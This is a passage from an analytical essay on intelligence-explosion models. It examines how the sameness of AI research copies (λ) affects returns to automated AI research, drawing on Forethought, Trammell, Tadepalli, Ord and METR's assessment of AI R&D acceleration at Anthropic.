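The second correction is to include the gains in capability that better software provides. The calculations so far have treated each doubling of software as a doubling of the number of copies. Forethought also converts gains in capability into extra copies, and the number of copies needed to match a given gain depends on λ.

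Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast with the same number of copies. Achieving the same speedup with the old model would take about 3.9 times as many copies when λ is 0.6, and about 7.6 times as many when λ is 0.4. The new model is just as useful in both cases. Lowering λ without updating the conversion from speedup to equivalent copies would wrongly shrink the new model's benefit, as if it consisted of extra copies.

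To correct for this, let q be the share of software's contribution to the pace of research that comes from capability, and let x be the λ of copies divided by the λ of humans. Only the part that comes from numbers shrinks, so

r for copies = r for humans × (q + (1 − q)x)

The next table applies this to Forethought's median r of 1.2. It also shows the chance that progress accelerates at first, assuming r for humans is log-uniformly distributed over Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6.

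| λ of copies | r, if software only adds copies | Chance of acceleration | r, if half the gain is capability | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 68% | 1.35 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 58% | 1.2 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.1 | 54% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 27% | 0.9 | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 27% |

At the median values, if half of the gain comes from capability, progress keeps accelerating until λ falls to 0.4. If capability's share is above five sixths, progress accelerates even when extra copies are worthless. The correction also makes the ceiling less restrictive. With half the gain from capability and no benefit from extra copies, 24 doublings take about 22 months, compared with more than ten years when software only adds copies.

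The share is hard to estimate. When Forethought counted only efficiency gains, it estimated an r of 1 to 2, compared with about 4 at the equivalent stage of its full estimate. This suggests that capability supplies more than half of the benefit. But subtracting one estimate from the other doesn't give the true share, because a company can often use the same improvement either to run its current model more cheaply or to train a better one. If extra copies were nearly useless, the company would presumably train the better model.

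Greater capability should also help with shared blind spots in particular, because all the copies of a model may miss an idea that its successor finds obvious. One training run would then remove the blind spot from the whole workforce, which no human organisation can do. However, the successor would have its own blind spots, and stronger models seem to share more of their errors than weaker ones do. The correction also relies on each gain in capability continuing to speed up research by as much as it does now.

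### A ceiling that rises

Assuming a fixed limit on the number of useful copies is probably too pessimistic, since the tools for organising research also improve. In Trammell's model, the limit depends on parallelization technology, so the outcome depends on how fast that technology improves once AI has automated research. Trammell distinguishes three cases.

We can add the ceiling to Forethought's model by assuming that the number of copies a company can use grows in proportion to S^c. Once the company has more copies than it can use, the growth rate of software becomes proportional to S^(αλc − β), and progress accelerates only if c is above 1/r. The last column of the table gives the values of c for r = 1.2.

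| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens | c |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input grows | The standard result holds | 1 or more |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but more slowly than research input | An explosion still happens, but more slowly | 0.83 to 1 |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but does not keep accelerating | 0.83 |

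Progress slows if c is below 0.83, and c = 0 corresponds to the fixed ceiling. At the threshold, each doubling of software has to raise the number of copies the company can use by about 78%. With an r of 3.6, about 21% would be enough.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, when a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. That is weak evidence that it would keep up with a population of AI researchers that doubles every few weeks. Past growth can't show that an explosion will follow, but it can rule one out if algorithms have improved more slowly than research input grew. The feedback loop would then be too weak to sustain an explosion, whatever happens to the ceiling on parallelization.

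Homogeneity affects both how high the ceiling is and how fast it rises. Copies that all draw on the same thousand ideas hit a ceiling early, and better project-management tools can't raise it because they add no ideas. It would rise only if the company made its copies more varied, or if new results and new models led to further ideas. The explosion could continue even with identical copies if each doubling of software brought 78% more useful ideas within reach, but nobody has measured this rate.

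Trammell also lists ways that progress could speed up without more copies. Each copy can become more intelligent. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found a competitor, and some growth models suggest that this would help technological progress a great deal.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI can perform and tasks that only people can.

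Software can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone can't sustain an explosion because the tasks left to people eventually limit progress, and capability gains alone can't because a fixed supply of chips gets spread over more and more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are above 1 for both.

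Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency. Each year, the work AI can do with a given amount of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The sources differ by a factor of ten on the first of these growth figures. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Under the calculation's assumptions, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Removing the share of this progress due to extra computing power gives returns of 3.45.

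When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, the efficiency condition held in 56% of the simulations, the capability condition in 85%, and both together in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are too uncertain to support such an estimate.

λ multiplies both returns in Tadepalli's model but is not among the six inputs that the simulations vary. It cancels out of the estimates, because they compare AI progress with the growth of a research staff that was mostly human. The 49% therefore assumes that automated research suffers exactly the human penalty. If the penalty for copies is heavier, very little room remains. A proportional fall in λ of 7%, from 0.6 to 0.56, brings the efficiency returns down to 1, whereas the capability returns could survive a fall of 71%. If copies had a λ of 0.45, the efficiency condition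 would hold in only about 31% of the simulations, judging from the published range. If they had a λ of 0.75, it would hold in about 75%.

This seems to contradict the second correction, in which smarter copies can make up for useless extra ones, but mostly because Tadepalli uses "capability" to mean only the range of tasks AI can do. A model that does the same task better, such as by choosing more promising experiments, counts as more efficient. Tadepalli's preferred estimate of efficiency comes from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of science questions, which would not measure the value of better judgement to a company whose extra copies all think alike. Tadepalli acknowledges that the paper leaves out an explosion driven by research taste beyond the human level.

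The model also assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within each task. Shared blind spots are a reason to doubt this, because adding copies doesn't help if none of them would choose the experiment that is needed. Tadepalli defends the assumption as more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole, which seems right for coding but less so for choosing a research direction. Because the model leaves out computing power for experiments, it can't show whether homogeneity would matter more or less than a shortage of chips.

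### Limits and loops outside the model

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) says that the standard equations describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion if better software means more workers of the same quality. Ord treats this as something like a lower bound, because AI companies could also work on making their systems more intelligent. Homogeneity slows a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion, because only extra copies drive a labour explosion.

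Ord's version of the standard model leaves out experiments, so labour is the only research input. Progress then accelerates whenever λ is above β. With a β of 0.25, λ could fall to 0.25, instead of 0.5, before progress stopped accelerating. A modeller who thinks experiments are rarely a constraint should therefore worry less about homogeneity, and one who thinks they are a severe constraint should worry more, because a smaller fall in λ would end the acceleration.

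Ord also emphasises generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to a better one. If this has a fixed minimum, software can't improve without limit in a finite time, however large each improvement is. This limit would apply equally to a varied team. But generation time also determines how long a shared blind spot lasts if only a new model can remove it. If training the next model takes three months, every copy keeps the blind spot for those three months, however many copies there are.

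Forethought tested a version of its model in which training takes time and companies use some of their software gains to shorten it. This hardly changed the chance of fitting three years of progress into one. The result depends on training runs getting shorter as progress speeds up, which Ord argues must happen for the most explosive kinds of growth.

Progress could also accelerate even if software research alone has an r below 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two more feedback loops, in which advances in one field make research in others more productive and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. A homogeneity penalty that kept software just below the threshold might therefore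 delay an explosion until hardware and the wider economy could contribute. The delay could still matter, because these loops involve factories and investment and would probably take years, whereas the software loop could take months.

### What Anthropic's acceleration shows about λ

AI already speeds up AI research, and the size of the speedup might provide evidence about λ. The best evidence of the speedup comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, whose staff had access to the company's internal data for eleven weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls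 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

These numbers are compatible with almost any λ. Suppose that AI assistance has made software research 1.8 times as fast. With α at 0.5, that speedup would take the equivalent of about 7 times as many researchers if λ is 0.6, and about 19 times as many if λ is 0.4. Determining which value is right would require knowing how much labour the AIs supplied, in units comparable with human work, and how much of their contribution came from speed and skill rather than numbers.

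The assessment does count against the most pessimistic view, that present-day copies are so alike that using more AI hardly helps. METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

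Even complete data from Anthropic would describe a different workforce from the one in the forecasts. People still choose many of the projects and judge the results, and the differences among those people help keep the copies from all doing the same thing. Homogeneity should also do the least harm on well-specified tasks, because a test can pick out the one good answer among many similar ones. Even if a company doubled its pace under these conditions, a workforce made up only of copies could still run out of ideas.

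The populations also differ in size, so a ceiling above the number of copies that Anthropic now runs would not show up in its results. Anthropic could learn more by comparing periods in which it ran different numbers of copies of the same model. Measuring the output of several models together would mix the benefit of more copies with the benefit of smarter ones, and the distinction between the two matters most for what happens after full automation.
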